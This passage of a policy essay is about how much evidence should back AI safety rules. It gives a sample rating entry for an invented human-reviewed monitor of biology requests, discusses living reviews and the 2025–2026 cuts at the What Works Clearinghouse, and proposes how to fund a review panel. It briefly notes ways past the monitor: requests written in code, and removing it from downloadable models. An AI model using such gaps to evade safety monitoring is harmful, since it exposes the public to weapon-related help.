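There is still a good case for the standard, because a ban aimed at the wrong risk deprives people of useful products and may use up the political support that a better measure needs. Bommasani and co-authors want to know the **marginal risk**, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If an attacker can find the same recipe with a search engine, restricting the chatbot achieves little, but stricter checks by companies that sell biological materials would help wherever the recipe came from.

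In 2025, the same 17 people and three others proposed ways for policy to produce evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, increase monitoring of harm after release, and protect outside researchers who attack models in good faith.

The two groups now agree on much. Both want disclosure, outside testing and incident reports before the evidence on AI risks is settled, and both note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty to delay regulation. They differ in emphasis on thresholds, which limit rules to models above a certain cost or amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds for process rules, because a badly placed one mostly causes extra paperwork, while Bommasani and co-authors warn against relying on them alone.

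People still disagree about how much evidence to require for burdensome measures against dangers that nobody can safely test. A high standard may delay such measures until people are hurt, while a low one could let almost any feared catastrophe justify almost any ban. It seems better to require more evidence when a mistaken measure would do more harm, as with the review queue and retraining. A government could then require registration on weak evidence, but it would need a stronger case for an outside assessment that delays every release by three months, even though both are process rules.

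### The published entry

A reader should be able to tell from an entry what the panel thinks, why, and whether the rating is still current. Here is a complete one for the invented review queue:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intervention | A second model flags dangerous-looking biology requests, and a trained person approves or blocks each answer. |
| Claim | The queue cuts by at least a tenth the number of people who get dangerous biological help from a chat model. |
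| Certainty | Low |
| Evidence | Two randomised trials with 380 volunteers in total. Success at a harmless stand-in task fell from 50% to 40%, a cut of 20% (plausible range roughly zero to 40%). |
| Reasons for downgrading | One level for indirectness: the volunteers weren't attackers and the task was a stand-in. One level for imprecision: the range includes no effect. |
| Scope statement | Holds for English-language chat models that people can reach only through the company's own service. Untested in other languages and in agents. Unsuitable for downloadable models, because users can remove the queue. |
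| Support factors | The second model flags most dangerous requests. Attackers have no equally capable model without a queue. |
| Known harms | Reviewers held up 4% of legitimate biology questions, for six hours on average. |
| Advice | Strongly for, if the model could give substantial help with a weapon. This puts avoiding a rare catastrophe above sparing scientists a short wait. Conditionally for, with weaker models. |
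| Interests | One member owns shares in a company that sells review queues, and did not score the trials. |
| Dates | Search up to 31 October 2026. Published 1 December 2026. Lapses 1 June 2027. |
| Review triggers | A model scores more than five points above the tested models on a named biology benchmark. A new trial with at least 200 volunteers finds a cut of less than a tenth. Someone gets dangerous help through a service that uses the queue. |

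The first trigger covers new model generations. It depends on a test score rather than a model's name, as does the scope statement suggested for the Anthropic models that METR reviewed.

If a panel counts a replication as failed only when the new trial's confidence interval excludes any cut of 10% or more, it could miss a trial that found no effect. Even if that trial were as large as the first two combined, its interval would run from about a 20% cut to a 20% rise.

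Incidents will happen even if the rating is right, because a queue that stops one in five attackers lets the other four through. After an incident, the panel should find out whether a support factor had failed, for example because the second model missed requests written in code.

Deciding the response beforehand also helps. The panel could promise to mark the entry "under review" within a week and to rate the evidence again within two months. It could also commit to making the advice conditional for all models if the combined estimate falls below a tenth. Bommasani and co-authors favour such if-then plans because people who disagree about what the evidence will show can still agree on how to respond to it.

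The lapse date is for changes that no trigger catches. An outdated rating looks the same as a current one, and appraisals can go out of date quickly. Uuk and colleagues' appraisal of loss of control was already behind the best models in the year it came out.

### Living reviews

A **living review** is one that a panel keeps updating as new studies appear. The traditional method is to search once, publish, and perhaps start again years later. For *Harnessing Innovation*, Anderson, Mohsin and Schoeffel (2025) worked with What Works Clearinghouse staff on how the clearinghouse could switch to living reviews.

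A topic would qualify if it is a high priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence is uncertain, and substantial new studies are likely soon. Many AI safety interventions would meet all three criteria, whereas a well-studied reading programme that nobody is testing any more would fail the last two.

The main change is in how people work. A standing panel replaces one that breaks up after each report, and members can join and leave without stopping the work. Reviewers search for new studies on a schedule. In health, good practice is to search at least every three months, and Anderson and colleagues suggest every six months for education. An AI panel should probably search every month. New studies can appear on the website as "under consideration" before anyone has graded them, so readers know they exist.

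Many education studies appear only on the websites of research firms and think tanks. The clearinghouse's staff and contractors had to search those sites by hand, partly because copyright law was unclear about automated tools. An AI panel would have the same problem with company reports and blog posts.

Suppose a panel keeps 40 entries, and a relevant study appears for each one every two months. That makes 240 studies a year. If two people each spend a day grading a study and half a day settling their differences, the grading takes 720 working days a year, or more than three full-time jobs. Searching, writing and answering complaints take more time.

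### The What Works Clearinghouse since 2025

The clearinghouse lost its contractors before it could adopt this plan. On 7 February 2025, the Trump administration decided to end all the clearinghouse's contracts, and in March it laid off most of the staff at the Institute of Education Sciences, the clearinghouse's parent body. One $23.3 million contract was meant to help outside evaluators meet the clearinghouse's standards. It lasted less than a month and ended before the help could begin, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)*.

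*Institute of Education Sciences*, a report published on 1 December 2026 by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the Department of Education cancelled 108 of the institute's contracts without consulting its acting director, and that the institute's staff fell from 192 to 22. The institute has since rehired at least seven of the people it laid off. Lieberman (2026), in *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows*, notes that it had already paid those seven a combined $300,000 in severance. The department's press secretary replied that the auditors had overlooked the institute's successes.

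In June 2025, the department told a court that it was reinstating the contract to operate the clearinghouse but none of the contracts to produce new content for it, according to Governing's *Under Court Pressure, Feds Restore Some Education Research Initiatives*. Some reviewing resumed later. The Institute of Education Sciences' notice *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (5 February 2026) reports 271 new study reviews since October.

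Later that month, the Institute of Education Sciences released a report on its future by Amber Northern, an adviser to the department. She recommended narrowing the clearinghouse to practice guides (recommendations for teachers on a topic) and related tools. It would stop its ad hoc reviews of individual studies and interventions, and AI would summarise the research on a topic before anyone decided what to review. Her reasons included a shrinking number of users and reviews that can take three years.

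As of December 2026, the clearinghouse still exists, but its future is unsettled. In October its website offered practice guides, intervention reports and study reviews. Northern said in August that the reorganisation had not yet reached some of the institute's work outside research (Sawchuk and Lieberman, 2026, *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding*). GAO found that the institute still had no strategic vision. Searches up to December 2026 found no decision to narrow the clearinghouse's scope.

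### Paying for an AI panel

The clearinghouse was easy to cut partly because the law that set up the institute doesn't mention it by name. The administration's lawyers argued in 2025 that the department had wide discretion over which evaluations to run, and that a single contract could be enough to meet a legal duty. In November 2026, a federal judge called the written record behind the staff cuts "paper-thin", but ruled that the court lacked the authority to reverse them. A law that creates an AI panel should therefore name the panel and state how often it must update its ratings.

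A legal mandate doesn't guarantee funding. In late November 2026, the White House budget office still hadn't released more than $450 million of the institute's funds for the year. An AI panel would be safer with several funders. If a funder has a 10% chance of pulling out each year, a panel with one funder has a 41% chance of losing it within five years. With four independent funders, the chance of losing all of them is about 3%. Four AI companies or four agencies of one government wouldn't be independent, because a market crash or an election could affect them all at once.

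Company money also creates a conflict of interest, since the panel would be rating its funders' safeguards. The panel could reduce this conflict by taking payment several years in advance, publishing the amounts, and giving funders no say over questions, members or ratings. A compulsory levy on AI developers would make it harder for a company to punish the panel for a bad rating, although the government collecting it could still withhold the money.

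The panel should also publish its scores and data so that others can continue the work if the panel closes. In education, the Federation of American Scientists' *Getting ‘What Works’ in Education into the Hands of Teachers and Students* names a university institute in Oregon and a clearinghouse on youth development as places outside government where living reviews could go ahead.

Northern's advice to stop reviewing individual interventions would suit an AI panel badly, because companies have to decide about particular safeguards and AI safety has no stock of graded studies to write guides from. A narrow scope still makes sense, since one full-time rater could keep about 12 entries up to date at the rate in the example above. The panel should add a thirteenth only when it has the money to maintain it.
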